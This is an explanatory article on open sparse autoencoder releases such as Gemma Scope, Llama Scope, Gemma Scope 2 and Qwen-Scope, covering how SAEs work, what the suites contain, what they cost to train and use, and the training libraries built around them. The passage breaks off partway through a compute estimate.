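# Open sparse autoencoder releases and how they shaped interpretability research

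## Sparse autoencoders and why training them was costly

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are small neural networks that researchers use to study large language models. An SAE takes the numbers a language model computes internally as it processes text and rewrites them as a combination of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. Researchers hope that each entry stands for something a person can recognize, such as Arabic script or a DNA sequence. The method is part of mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain how neural networks arrive at their outputs.

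Training SAEs on a modern language model is expensive enough that AI companies did much of the ambitious work in the method's first years. Starting in 2024, some of those companies and several outside groups released trained SAEs for free, along with software for training and browsing them. These releases let more people do this research and may also have influenced which experiments they ran.

### Activations, the residual stream and superposition

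A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers). The vector passes through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention block, which moves information between tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each token separately. Both add their results to the token's running vector, which researchers call the residual stream. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan et al., 2024), the paper that accompanied a large release of sparse autoencoders by Google DeepMind, describes the residual stream as the bottleneck through which earlier layers communicate with all later ones. The model's activations are the numbers at any of these points in the network for a given token.

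Researchers learn little from reading a model's activations one number at a time. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) reports a single neuron in a small language model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. The usual explanation, called the superposition hypothesis, is that a model represents more concepts than it has dimensions. A space of n dimensions can hold only n directions at right angles to one another, but it can hold far more that are almost at right angles. If each concept has its own direction, and only a few concepts are present on any one token, the overlaps between directions cause little interference.

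The concepts that a model supposedly represents in this way are its features. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) says that it is still unclear whether the superposition hypothesis is fundamentally valid or merely useful, and that nobody has a satisfying formal definition of a feature. If the hypothesis is roughly right, it suggests looking for a large set of directions from which any given activation vector can be reproduced by adding a handful together in the right amounts. Mathematicians had studied this problem, called sparse dictionary learning, for decades before anyone applied it to language models.

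### How an SAE works

Let x be an activation vector with n entries. The SAE has M dictionary entries, or latents, with M much larger than n. Its first half, the encoder, computes how active each latent is:

f(x) = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

W_enc is a matrix with one row per latent, b_enc is a list of offsets, and σ is a function that sets most of the results to zero. The second half, the decoder, rebuilds the activation vector from the latents that remain:

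x̂ = W_dec f(x) + b_dec

Each column of W_dec is the direction that belongs to one latent. Training adjusts the matrices and offsets to make the following quantity small, on average, over a very large number of activation vectors:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ · S(f(x))

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second is a penalty S on having many active latents, and the researcher sets its weight λ. In the version that Lieberum and colleagues trained, S is the number of active latents. The average of that number over many tokens, called L0, is the standard measure of sparsity. A lower L0 means a sparser SAE.

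As a two-dimensional example of the penalty, take x = (3, 4.5) and three latents with unit-length directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). Let the rows of W_enc equal these directions and let all offsets be zero. Multiplying x by W_enc gives 3, 4.5 and 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 4.5 = 5.4 for the three latents. Suppose σ sets everything below 5 to zero. Then only the third latent is active, and the decoder returns 5.4 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3.24, 4.32). The squared error is 0.24² + 0.18² = 0.09. With λ = 0.1 and one active latent, the loss is 0.09 + 0.1 = 0.19.

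The first two latents, at values 3 and 4.5, can also describe the same vector. They rebuild x exactly, but the penalty for two active latents brings the loss to 0.20, so training favors the single latent. With λ = 0.05, the loss is 0.14 for the single latent and 0.10 for the pair, so training favors the pair. The language model is the same in both cases. If it really stored two separate concepts along the two axes, and they often occurred together, an SAE with the stronger penalty could fuse them into one latent. Earlier work found such fused latents in toy models, and Lieberum and colleagues list the problem among the open questions about SAEs.

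The example also shows why it helps to distinguish a latent, which is part of the SAE, from a feature, which the language model is supposed to contain. Bricken and colleagues, like most early writers, used "feature" for both, which makes it easy to mistake a fact about the SAE for one about the model.

SAE designs differ mainly in σ and in the penalty. The first language-model SAEs used ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, and an L1 penalty, which is the sum of the latents' values. The L1 penalty stands in for the number of active latents, which gradient-based training cannot minimize directly, but it also makes the SAE systematically underestimate how active its latents are. In the example above, an L1 penalty with λ = 1 would lower the best value for the third latent from 5.4 to 4.9. Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues call this effect shrinkage in *Improving Sparse Decomposition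 of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, and their gated SAEs compute whether a latent is active separately from its value. TopK SAEs drop the penalty, keep the k largest latents on each token and set the rest to zero, which fixes L0 in advance. JumpReLU SAEs learn a separate threshold for each latent, leave values above it unchanged and set those below it to zero, so the number of active latents can vary from token to token.

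### Two measures of quality

Researchers usually plot L0 against one of two measures of how faithful the reconstruction is. Fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) divides the SAE's average squared error by the error from always guessing the average activation vector. If the average in the example were (0, 0), that guess would have a squared error of 29.25, and the SAE's 0.09 would give an FVU of about 0.3 percent on that vector. The other measure is how much worse the language model predicts the next token when researchers replace the true activations at one point with the SAE's reconstruction and run the remaining layers on it.

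The second measure is closer to what researchers care about, but its scale is hard to interpret. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) inserted an SAE with 16 million latents into OpenAI's GPT-4. The SAE scored 98.2 percent on a common scale where deleting the residual stream activations counts as zero. Yet the model's loss with the SAE in place only matched that of a model trained with 10 percent of GPT-4's compute. Deleting the activations damages the model so much that even a poor reconstruction gets a high score.

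Neither measure shows that a latent corresponds to a true feature, because both evaluate the reconstruction as a whole, and very different dictionaries can reconstruct equally well. In an extreme case described by Gao and colleagues, an infinitely wide SAE with one active latent per token could assign a latent to every possible activation vector, reconstructing perfectly but revealing no structure. Sharkey and colleagues describe a less extreme failure in real SAEs called feature absorption, in which a latent for "begins with e" does not activate on the word "elephant" because a separate elephant latent already covers it. The penalty favors this because fewer latents are active, although a person would consider the resulting concept broken.

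SAEs are hard to evaluate because there is no list of the model's actual features to check latents against, according to *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (Shu, Wu and colleagues, 2025). Bricken and colleagues spent considerable time looking for a single metric that would show whether an SAE was working and found nothing satisfactory. The practical usefulness of SAEs is also uncertain. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, a post by researchers who had tested SAEs on classification tasks, warns that reconstruction loss may be a poor guide to how well SAEs perform the tasks people want them for.

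Evidence about an individual latent has to come from examining that latent. Bricken and colleagues examined one that seemed to respond to Arabic script. Arabic script made up 0.13 percent of the training tokens, but 81 percent of the tokens on which the latent was active and 98 percent of those on which it was strongly active. Setting the latent to zero made the model worse at predicting Arabic text. A latent from a second language model, trained from a different random starting point, had activity that correlated at 0.91 with that of the first latent. These results are much better evidence about the latent than a low FVU, though Bricken and colleagues chose the latents they studied in detail partly because they were easy to analyze.

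### Where the cost comes from

A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on activations to detect one concept they already have in mind. It has few parameters, one weight for each entry of the activation vector plus an offset, and it needs relatively few labeled examples. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind used 4,046 prompts to train probes for harmful requests in work they published in March 2025. An SAE, by contrast, trains without labels and has to account for everything the activations contain, so it needs a wide dictionary and an enormous amount of data.

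Lieberum and colleagues trained each SAE for Gemma 2 9B, an open Google model with about nine billion parameters, on activations from between 4 and 16 billion tokens. Storing 8 billion activation vectors from a single point in a single layer took about 100 tebibytes, which works out to roughly 3,500 numbers per vector. A probe on those vectors has about 3,500 weights, while an SAE with 131,000 latents has around 900 million. Producing the activations also requires running the language model over all that text before training starts. Generating them again typically cost at least ten times as much as keeping them on disk for 10 to 100 days.

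Training a single SAE is feasible for a well-equipped laboratory. Lieberum and colleagues report a speed of 45 milliseconds per batch of 4,096 vectors on eight of Google's older AI chips. At that speed, training on 8 billion vectors takes about a day, provided the disks can deliver more than a gibibyte of data per second. But each SAE covers only one site in one layer. Gemma 2 9B has 42 layers, and the team trained SAEs at three sites in each: the attention output, the MLP output and the residual stream. That makes 126 SAEs at a single width and level of sparsity. Nobody knows the right value of λ in advance, and the worked example shows how much the choice can matter, so the team trained several SAEs per site at different settings. Five settings per site would require 630 training runs. A researcher can skip most of these runs when studying one layer, but not when tracing a computation from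 layer to layer.

Latents that fail during training raise the cost further. In large SAEs, many latents stop responding to any input, and Gao and colleagues saw up to 90 percent die when they took no countermeasures. They cite an Anthropic SAE in which only 12 million of 34 million latents were alive. Their remedies cut the share of dead latents to 7 percent in their largest SAE, but finding those remedies took additional experiments.

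Almost all of these resources go into an SAE before its first use. Researchers need a new probe for each new concept, but anyone with a copy of a trained SAE can search its latents for any number of concepts with little further computation. SAEs were an obvious thing to share because they were hard to train but easy to copy.

### From the first SAEs to Google DeepMind's step back

Yun and colleagues applied sparse dictionary learning to language models in 2021. Work on SAEs took off in September 2023, when Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues trained them on language-model activations in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*. Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic followed on October 4. They studied a one-layer model, tiny by commercial standards, and decomposed its 512 MLP neurons into 4,096 latents using 8 billion activation vectors.

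The companies then trained SAEs at larger scale. In a 2024 progress update, Google DeepMind's interpretability team said its two main goals were to extend SAEs to larger language models and to do more basic science on SAEs. On May 21, *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly et al., 2024) described SAEs trained at Anthropic on Claude 3 Sonnet, one of the company's commercial models. OpenAI's 16-million-latent SAE for GPT-4 followed in June. Outsiders could not rerun this work because neither company had released the underlying language model. OpenAI did publish its code and a set of SAEs for GPT-2 small, a far weaker model from 2019. Gemma Scope, for Google's open Gemma 2 models, came out that summer, and Llama Scope, for Meta's Llama 3.1, came out in the autumn.

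In a January 2025 review, Sharkey and colleagues called sparse dictionary learning, the family of methods that includes SAEs, the most popular unsupervised approach to decomposing networks. They also spent several pages on its defects. Two months later, Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported that SAEs had done worse than linear probes at detecting harmful requests. They said their team was giving fundamental SAE research a lower priority, and speculated that the field had invested too much in it. The team kept SAEs as a tool, particularly for exploring unexplained model behavior.

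How big a reversal this was depends on what people had hoped SAEs would do. Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher who discussed the post with its authors, thought that many people had seen SAEs as a step toward an exhaustive and highly accurate account of a model's computation, and that they had good reason to change their views substantially. He had always treated SAEs as an approximate tool, a kind of elaborate clustering, and saw less reason to change his own view.

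### Confirmatory and adversarial studies

The sequence of events doesn't show whether researchers could have found the weaknesses earlier, or whether free SAEs helped or hindered them. Answering these questions requires distinguishing confirmatory from adversarial studies. In a confirmatory study, researchers apply, illustrate or refine SAEs on the assumption that they work. In an adversarial study, researchers run a test that SAEs could realistically fail. For example, they might compare SAEs with a strong baseline, which is a simpler or established method on the same task, or with a random control, which is the same analysis on a randomized model or SAE, where there should be no learned structure to find.

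Suppose a student downloads an SAE, searches for latents that are active on legal contracts, and finds one. She increases its value while the model is writing, and the output starts to read like a contract. Her study is confirmatory. It may be careful and its result may be true, but hardly any outcome would have counted against SAEs, because if the first latent had done nothing, she would have tried another. Now suppose a second student tests whether the same latent identifies contracts better than a linear probe trained on 200 labeled documents, and whether an SAE trained on a model with random weights has a latent that does just as well. This study is adversarial even if the SAE does better in both comparisons, because either one could have counted against SAEs.

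Many papers both build on SAEs and test them. Rajamanoharan and colleagues set out to improve SAEs, which assumes they are worth improving, but they also had raters judge latents from the old and new designs without knowing which was which, a test that could have favored the old design. Gao and colleagues checked on 61 classification tasks whether single latents matched known concepts, and found that they did better than single entries of the residual stream. This baseline is weak, since few people would expect one raw entry of an activation vector to track a concept. For papers like these, it is more useful to classify each experiment than the whole paper, because a count that gives each paper a single label will depend on how the person counting treats the mixed cases.

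## What Gemma Scope and Llama Scope released

A suite is a set of SAEs trained on many layers of one language model and released together. Before the summer of 2024, researchers usually had SAEs for only one layer of a modern language model. Gemma Scope and Llama Scope covered every layer of models that anyone could download. Everyone who used these suites inherited the technical choices made in training them.

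### Gemma Scope

Google DeepMind announced Gemma Scope on July 31, 2024. Most of the suite covers Gemma 2 2B, which has 78 sites across 26 layers, and Gemma 2 9B, which has 126 sites. The team trained SAEs of two widths at each site. The narrower width is 16,384 latents for both models, and the wider is 65,536 for the 2B model and 131,072 for the 9B model. This makes 408 SAEs, consistent with the "more than 400" that Lieberum and colleagues report for the main release. They count more than 30 million latents in total, though many probably overlap. Most of these SAEs come in several levels of sparsity, and counting each version separately gives over 2,000.

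The remaining SAEs serve narrower purposes. At one middle layer of each model, the team trained a series of residual-stream SAEs, each twice as wide as the last, from 16,384 to 524,288 latents. Researchers can use the series to study feature splitting, in which one latent in a narrow SAE seems to split into several specialized latents in a wider one. The team also trained SAEs with about a million latents at three layers of each model, as well as SAEs for three layers of Gemma 2 27B and three layers of the chat version of the 9B model.

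Gemma Scope also includes transcoders, but only for the 2B model. A transcoder has the same structure as an SAE but predicts the output of a model component, normally an MLP, from that component's input. It therefore approximates the MLP's computation, whereas an SAE on the MLP's output shows only the result. This makes transcoders useful for circuit analysis, which traces a computation through the model step by step.

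Google released the SAEs under the CC-BY-4.0 license, which lets anyone use, change and redistribute them, including commercially, as long as they give credit. The Gemma 2 models have a separate license. The release also included evaluation results, a tutorial, a library called Mishax for accessing a model's activations, and an interactive demo on the Neuronpedia website.

Lieberum and colleagues ended their paper with a list of open problems for users of the suite. Some are based on the assumption that SAEs work, such as finding the algorithm that Gemma 2 2B uses for addition. Others invite adversarial research, such as testing whether SAEs find the "true" concepts in a model, checking how robust claims about the interpretability of latents are, and applying SAEs to real tasks "compared to fair baselines". DeepMind therefore intended the suite for more than demonstrations.

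### Llama Scope

Three months later, in October 2024, a team mostly from Fudan University in Shanghai released a suite for Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. *Llama Scope* (He, Shu et al., 2024) describes the release as 256 SAEs, one for each combination of 32 layers, four positions per layer and two widths (32,768 and 131,072 latents). The models at one of the four positions are transcoders, so strictly the suite has 192 SAEs and 64 transcoders. Together they have about 21 million latents.

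Llama Scope trained TopK SAEs with 50 active latents per token, then replaced the fixed count with a threshold chosen so that 50 latents are active on average. The suite has only this one level of sparsity, while Gemma Scope has several. To test whether a result depends on sparsity, a researcher using Gemma Scope can load another file, but one using Llama Scope would have to train a new SAE.

Zhengfu He and colleagues tested the Llama Scope latents by giving GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, the 20 passages on which each sampled latent was most active. They also inspected some latents by hand and found no discernible pattern in about 10 percent of them. They note that a test based only on strong activations can miss a latent that behaves differently when it is weakly active.

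Llama Scope is easier to reproduce than Gemma Scope. The team published its training code and used SlimPajama, a public text collection, whereas Google's training text is proprietary. A token of text takes up two bytes, but its activation vector in Llama 3.1 8B takes up about 8,000, so the team generated activations in small batches, trained on them and discarded them instead of storing them. The team says a single Nvidia A100, a common data-center chip, is enough to train an SAE this way, but the language model has to process the text again for each additional SAE at the same place in the model.

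*When Are Sparse Feature Interventions Actually Localized?* (2026) reports that the released files contain thresholds and a scaling factor that the loading library did not apply automatically. Leaving these out produced degenerate activations, which a user could easily have blamed on the SAEs, or the whole method, instead of a loading error.

### Gemma Scope 2 and other later suites

Google DeepMind released a second suite on December 19, 2025, nine months after its interpretability team lowered the priority of fundamental SAE research. Gemma Scope 2 covers all five sizes of Gemma 3, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters, in both base versions, which have only learned to continue text, and chat versions, which are trained further to answer users. Google DeepMind's announcement, *Gemma Scope 2* (2025), reports more than one trillion trained parameters in total and calls the suite the largest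 open release of interpretability tools by an AI lab that the company knows of.

*Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) describes two tiers of SAEs. The first covers every layer, with SAEs of about 16,000 and 256,000 latents at target L0 values of 10 and 100. For the 4B model, which has 34 layers, this tier contains 408 SAEs, not counting those for the chat version. The second tier covers four layers of each model and offers a wider choice, with up to a million latents and target L0 values of 10, 50 and 150. For one combination of width and L0 at these four layers, the team also released copies trained from different random starting points, so users can check whether a latent appears again when training is repeated.

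The new suite focuses much more on computations that span several layers. It has transcoders for every layer and adds two kinds of multi-layer model. A crosscoder learns one dictionary for the activations of several layers, so a concept that persists from layer to layer can have a single latent instead of a near-copy in each SAE. A cross-layer transcoder does the same for MLPs, predicting their outputs throughout the model from their inputs. Cross-layer transcoders take a lot of compute to train because their size grows roughly with the square of the number of layers, and the team trained them only for the two smallest models.

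McDougall and colleagues also changed how they trained ordinary SAEs. They used the Matryoshka technique, which trains nested portions of the dictionary so that the first latents must give a usable reconstruction on their own. Google DeepMind says this fixes certain flaws in the first suite. They added a penalty that eliminated latents active on more than 10 percent of tokens.

The largest recent suite outside Google comes from Alibaba's Qwen Team. In May, *Qwen-Scope* (2026) introduced 14 groups of SAEs for seven Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models. Two of the seven are mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of their parameters on each token. The SAEs cover every layer but only the residual stream, so a user can't separate what attention contributes from what the MLP contributes. A month later, *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) filled part of this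 gap with SAEs at three sites per layer for chat versions of Qwen3. Smaller releases include transcoders for four Qwen 3 models under the MIT license and cross-layer transcoders for Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) lists both sets and used the cross-layer transcoders with their author's permission.

| | Gemma Scope | Llama Scope | Gemma Scope 2 | Qwen-Scope |
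|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release | July 2024 | October 2024 | December 2025 | May 2026 |
| Models with every layer covered | Gemma 2 2B and 9B | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 3, 270M to 27B | Seven Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models |
| Sites | Residual stream, attention, MLP | Residual stream, attention, MLP | Residual stream, attention, MLP | Residual stream |
| Transcoders | 2B only | Every layer | Every layer | None |
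| Latents per SAE, every layer | 16K and 65K (2B); 16K and 131K (9B) | 33K and 131K | 16K and 256K | 32K to 128K, depending on the model |
| L0 | Several levels | About 50 | 10 and 100; more at four layers | 50 and 100 |
| Training text | Google's own | Public | Google's own, plus chats for chat models | Qwen's own |
| SAEs for chat models | 9B, three layers | None | All five sizes | 27B only |

### What a suite costs to produce

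The 100 or so tebibytes of activations for one site in one layer of Gemma 2 9B come from vectors of 3,584 numbers, at four bytes per number:

8 × 10⁹ tokens × 3,584 numbers × 4 bytes ≈ 1.15 × 10¹⁴ bytes ≈ 104 tebibytes

Repeating this calculation for all 126 sites in the 9B model and all 78 sites in the 2B model, whose vectors have 2,304 numbers, gives about 18 pebibytes. Lieberum and colleagues report about 17 pebibytes for the same set. Their total is about 20 pebibytes because some SAEs needed more tokens and the 27B model needed its own activations. Gemma Scope 2 required about 110 petabytes, roughly five times that total.

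Lieberum and colleagues say that they used over 20 percent as much computation for Gemma Scope as it took to train GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. GPT-3 took about 3.14 × 10²³ arithmetic operations, so 20 percent is about 6.3 × 10²². In their announcement, they also put the figure at about 15 percent of the training compute of Gemma 2 9B.

Turning this into money takes a few assumptions. Suppose an outside group rents chips that can perform 2 × 10¹⁴ operations per second at 16-bit precision, gets half of that speed in practice, and pays between $1.20 and $2.00 per chip per hour. Then:

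6.3 × 10²² operations ÷ 10¹⁴ per second = 6.3 × 10⁸ seconds ≈ 175,000 hours

175,000 hours × $1.20 to $2.00 ≈ $210,000 to $350,000

This estimate is probably too low. The 20 percent is a minimum, and the team used 32-bit precision, which is usually slower. Lieberum and colleagues report a speed for their older chips that works out to about 6.4 × 10¹³ operations per second per chip. At that speed, the same work would take about 270,000 chip-hours.

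The estimate also leaves out salaries and storage. Google has its own disks, but a group renting cloud storage at an assumed $20 per terabyte per month would pay about $450,000 a month to keep 20 pebibytes, more than the whole bill for computation. Such a group would surely work through the layers a few at a time instead, or generate activations as needed, as He and colleagues did. Either way, few university groups could have produced a suite like this on an ordinary research budget.

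Training a single SAE with 131,072 latents on Gemma 2 9B costs about $1,000 at most, though a team that needs several attempts to find good settings will pay more. Training a network takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token. This SAE has about 940 million parameters, so training it on 8 billion tokens takes about 4.5 × 10¹⁹ operations. On the assumptions above, that is 125 chip-hours, or $150 to $250. Running Gemma 2 9B over the text to produce the activations takes about two operations per parameter for each token, which adds 400 chip-hours, or $480 to $800.

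How much a free suite saved therefore depended on the project. A researcher studying a single layer saved perhaps a thousand dollars and a good deal of engineering, which could still decide whether a student without a budget did the project at all. The savings rose to hundreds of thousands of dollars for tracing a computation through every layer, which is the kind of work Lieberum and colleagues had in mind when they chose to cover every layer.

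### What a user pays

The smallest SAE for the residual stream of Gemma 2 9B has an encoder matrix and a decoder matrix of 3,584 × 16,384 numbers each, plus an offset and a threshold for each latent and an offset for each entry of the activation vector:

2 × 3,584 × 16,384 + 2 × 16,384 + 3,584 ≈ 117.5 million parameters

At four bytes per parameter, that file is 470 megabytes. The version with 131,072 latents is about 3.8 gigabytes, and the version with a million latents is about 30 gigabytes. Lieberum and colleagues found that users can run the SAEs and the language model at 16-bit precision with negligible loss of quality, which halves these sizes.

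In practice, anyone who could run the language model could now also study it with a small SAE, which needs far less memory than the model. At 16-bit precision, the nine billion parameters of Gemma 2 9B take up about 18 gigabytes, so the model and one small SAE fit on a high-end consumer graphics card with 24 gigabytes. Gemma 2 2B and an SAE for it need less than 6 gigabytes, which many gaming computers and free online notebooks have. Processing a token with the small SAE adds only about one percent to the computation needed to run the 9B model.

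Circuit analysis takes more memory because it uses many SAEs at once. The smallest residual-stream SAEs for all 42 layers take up about 10 gigabytes at 16-bit precision, and including the other two sites roughly triples that. Renting a larger chip for a few hours is still enough.

### Choices that a release makes for its users

Researchers who download an SAE are limited to the language model, training text, layers, widths and sparsity levels that its makers chose. If they need an option outside the suite, they have to train a new SAE themselves, which is the work the release was supposed to save them.

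The choice of language model is the part of a release that affects research longest. In July 2026, two years after the release of Gemma Scope, *When Are Sparse Feature Interventions Actually Localized?* still used the chat version of Gemma 2 9B as its main subject, along with Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B, even though much newer models existed. Researchers can have good reasons to stay with an old model, such as comparison with earlier results, but a finding about Gemma 2 may not hold for a model that is larger or trained differently.

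Gemma Scope 2 has influenced which layers researchers study. Google's *Gemma Scope 2* model card for the chat version of Gemma 3 4B recommends using SAEs from four selected layers (9, 17, 22 and 29) for anything other than full circuit analysis. *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations* (2026) analyzes only these layers of the 4B model, and only the selected layers of the two smaller models. *Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?* (2026), a study of medical advice, also uses these four layers for the 4B model. They are a reasonable sample because they are spread over the depth of the model, but if many teams use the same four, agreement between their results is weak evidence about the other 30.

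Users did not always follow Google's advice on width and sparsity. Google generally recommends SAEs with 64,000 or 256,000 latents and a medium L0 of 30 to 60, but the example code on the same page loads one with 16,000 latents and a small L0. The medical study used 16,384 latents, and so did *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (2026), which tested descriptions of latents across languages and also chose a low L0. Researchers may have copied the example or wanted smaller files. The 2026 paper repeated its analysis of Gemma 3 27B with other widths and L0 values and found that its main result held. Google had already released SAEs with those settings, so no new ones had to be trained.

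Suites also differ in ways that can look like differences between language models. The medical study compared Gemma 3 with Qwen3 8B, using SAEs from Gemma Scope 2 and Qwen-Scope. The Gemma SAEs had a reconstruction error of about 14 percent and the Qwen SAE about 34 percent. The suites also use different activation functions, and the Qwen SAE had four times as many latents. If the analysis finds a concept in Gemma but not in Qwen, the Qwen model may lack it, or the concept may be in the third of the signal that the SAE failed to reconstruct.

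An SAE can only learn concepts that appear in its training text. Lieberum and colleagues measured how much the Gemma Scope SAEs harmed the language model's predictions on several kinds of text. The SAEs did best on formulaic mathematics and worst on Europarl, a multilingual collection. The team suspected that they did poorly on Europarl because their training text was mostly English. The Llama Scope team cut every training document off after 1,024 tokens. On documents eight times as long, the reconstruction error near the end was 12 percent higher than on the training data. These average losses are modest, but an SAE could miss a rare concept entirely without changing the average much.

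### Chat-model SAEs without chat replies

Lieberum and colleagues trained the SAEs for the chat version of Gemma 2 9B on the same pretraining documents they used for the base model, not on conversations. They put the marker that opens a user's turn before each document and the marker that opens the model's turn after it, then recorded the chat model's activations. The recordings therefore covered the model processing documents as if a user had sent them, but not writing answers. Concepts that matter mainly in replies, such as being about to refuse a request, may have been rare or missing in this data.

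Training SAEs on base models looked harmless at the time. Kissane and colleagues had found that these SAEs usually also work on the chat models derived from the base models. Lieberum and colleagues checked this for Gemma Scope on 1,024 replies generated by the chat model. Inserting the base-model SAEs harmed the chat model's predictions only slightly more than inserting SAEs trained on the chat model itself. Zhengfu He and colleagues similarly found that Llama Scope's base-model SAEs worked on real chats at every layer except the last.

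There are two reasons to be careful with this result. First, the Gemma comparison did not include any SAE trained on real replies. It shows that two kinds of SAE trained on pretraining text perform about equally well, but not how much better an SAE trained on conversations would do. Second, the base-model SAEs looked worse when measured by variance unexplained than by their effect on the model's predictions. Lieberum and colleagues suggested that chat training may add some new features that have little effect on predicting the next token. An SAE could miss these features and still score well on prediction, even though they might be the ones a safety researcher is looking for.

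This became important when researchers such as Smith and colleagues began testing SAEs on safety tasks. If an SAE trained on pretraining documents does worse than a linear probe, the cause may be the method or the training text, and researchers can tell which only by testing an SAE trained on suitable text.

DeepMind changed its training procedure for Gemma Scope 2. McDougall and colleagues had each Gemma 3 chat model answer user prompts from two public collections of conversations, then continued training the base-model SAEs on the results. Users can therefore compare an SAE before and after it was trained on the chat model's replies.

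Other researchers have kept relying on transfer. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* argues that chat models are closer to what people use in practice, but its team trained the SAEs for them on FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages. The Qwen Team also used pretraining data for its one set of chat-model SAEs. In August 2026, *When Safety Speaks a Language*, a study of how safety behavior and language are entangled, applied Gemma Scope's base-model SAEs to the chat version of Gemma 2 9B, citing the earlier transfer results as support. The study concerns conversation in multiple languages, but Gemma Scope's training data included little conversational or multilingual text. The average transfer scores are weak evidence that these SAEs capture the particular concepts the study depends on, though that doesn't make its findings wrong.

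## Training libraries and the Neuronpedia feature browser

A released SAE is a file of numbers. To learn anything from it, a researcher needs software that runs the language model, copies out the right activations, applies the encoder and finds the texts that make each latent active. Several groups began writing this software in late 2023 and early 2024, before the large suites came out. By 2026, researchers could do much of this work with only a web browser.

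### Four training libraries

A training library runs a language model over a large text collection, records the model's activations at one site and trains an SAE on them. Sam Marks and Aaron Mueller released one of the first, dictionary_learning, in late 2023. They explain in *Some open-source dictionaries and dictionary learning infrastructure* (2023) that they wanted SAEs for another project and had none. They trained their own on Pythia-70m, a six-layer model from the nonprofit research group EleutherAI, and shared the SAEs and the code.

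Marks and Mueller mostly followed Anthropic's published recipe, with some changes. They couldn't store activations for their whole dataset, so they kept a buffer drawn from a few thousand passages and refilled it whenever it was half empty. Too many latents died in the first few optimizer steps, so they made those steps smaller. Even then, only 12 to 23 percent of the latents in their wider SAEs were alive. These SAEs still seemed to have more interpretable latents than the narrower ones, although the narrower ones reconstructed activations better in almost every layer. Marks and Mueller suspected that some very frequently active latents improved the narrower SAEs' scores without being interpretable. They thought the SAEs were good enough to start a project with, and expected people to swap in better ones later.

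SAELens was originally called mats_sae_training, after MATS (ML Alignment & Theory Scholars), a mentoring program for newcomers where the library's first author, Joseph Bloom, was working on SAEs. The library trains SAEs, but many users need it only to load SAEs that others have trained. Decode Research's *SAELens* documentation explains how to load an SAE with a single command and how to write a converter for SAEs from other libraries. The loaded SAE works with any model written in PyTorch, the most common software for neural networks.

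EleutherAI's library, sparsify, is deliberately simpler. It trains TopK SAEs and transcoders, and it computes activations during training instead of saving them to disk. EleutherAI's *Sparsify transformers with SAEs and transcoders* acknowledges that this makes it slower to try several settings on the same model and text. In the estimates for Gemma 2 9B, producing 8 billion activation vectors took about 400 chip-hours, and training one wide SAE on them took 125. Five training runs, one after another, would take 2,625 chip-hours if the model had to process the text each time, but 1,025 if the team stored the activations. Storing them would save $1,900 to $3,200 in computing, but a month of storage would cost about $2,300 at the earlier assumed price of $20 per terabyte, so recomputing can be as sensible for a small group.

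Fudan University's Llama Scope team published its code as Language-Model-SAEs and later renamed it Llamascopium. The library can spread training over many chips, including Huawei's Ascend, and it also trains crosscoders and cross-layer transcoders. OpenMOSS credits mats_sae_training for much of the design on its *Llamascopium* page. The library can also load SAEs in the SAELens format and convert its own to that format, so researchers can check many results from one library in the other.

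| | SAELens | dictionary_learning | sparsify | Llamascopium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activations | Buffer or disk | Buffer | Computed as needed | Computed as needed or saved in advance |
| Released SAEs it loads | Gemma Scope and many others | Its makers' own, for Pythia-70m | EleutherAI's own | Its makers' own and SAELens-format SAEs |
| Evaluation | At intervals during training | Reconstruction, L0, share of live latents, effect on the model's predictions | Effect on the model's predictions still on the to-do list | Separate evaluation program |

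These built-in checks mostly measure reconstruction and sparsity. Researchers who want to know how well an SAE performs on practical tasks need a separate package such as SAEBench, which compares SAEs on eight metrics.

### From a sentence to a latent

To see which latents are active when Gemma 2 2B reads a ten-token sentence, a researcher first loads an SAE. In SAELens, she gives the names of the release and the file, for example those of the Gemma Scope SAE with 16,384 latents for the residual stream at layer 12. In 2023, she would usually have had to train this SAE herself. Even with a downloaded file, she would have had to write code that applied the same activation function and scaling its makers used. The loading problem with Llama Scope's thresholds shows that applying these can still go wrong when a library does it automatically.

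Next she runs the sentence through the model and copies the residual stream at layer 12, which gives her ten vectors of 2,304 numbers. SAE libraries save her little work at this step, because general tools for reading a model's activations, such as TransformerLens, existed before them. SAELens builds on those tools.

She then passes the vectors to the SAE's encoder, which returns a table of 10 × 16,384 = 163,840 numbers, almost all of them zero. If the SAE has an L0 of 100, about 1,000 entries are active. She can sort them by size and keep the strongest few for each token. Once the SAE has loaded correctly, this takes a few lines of code with or without a library.

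All she has at this point is numbers, such as latent 9,417 with a value of 32 on the sixth token. To find out what that latent responds to, she needs to see other texts on which it is active. Without a browser she would have to run the model and the SAE over a large text collection and record every activation. EleutherAI's *Automated Interpretability*, the documentation for a labeling library called delphi, recommends at least 10 million tokens. Gemma 2 2B has about 2.6 billion parameters, so at two operations per parameter for each token:

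2 × 2.6 × 10⁹ × 10⁷ = 5.2 × 10¹⁶ operations

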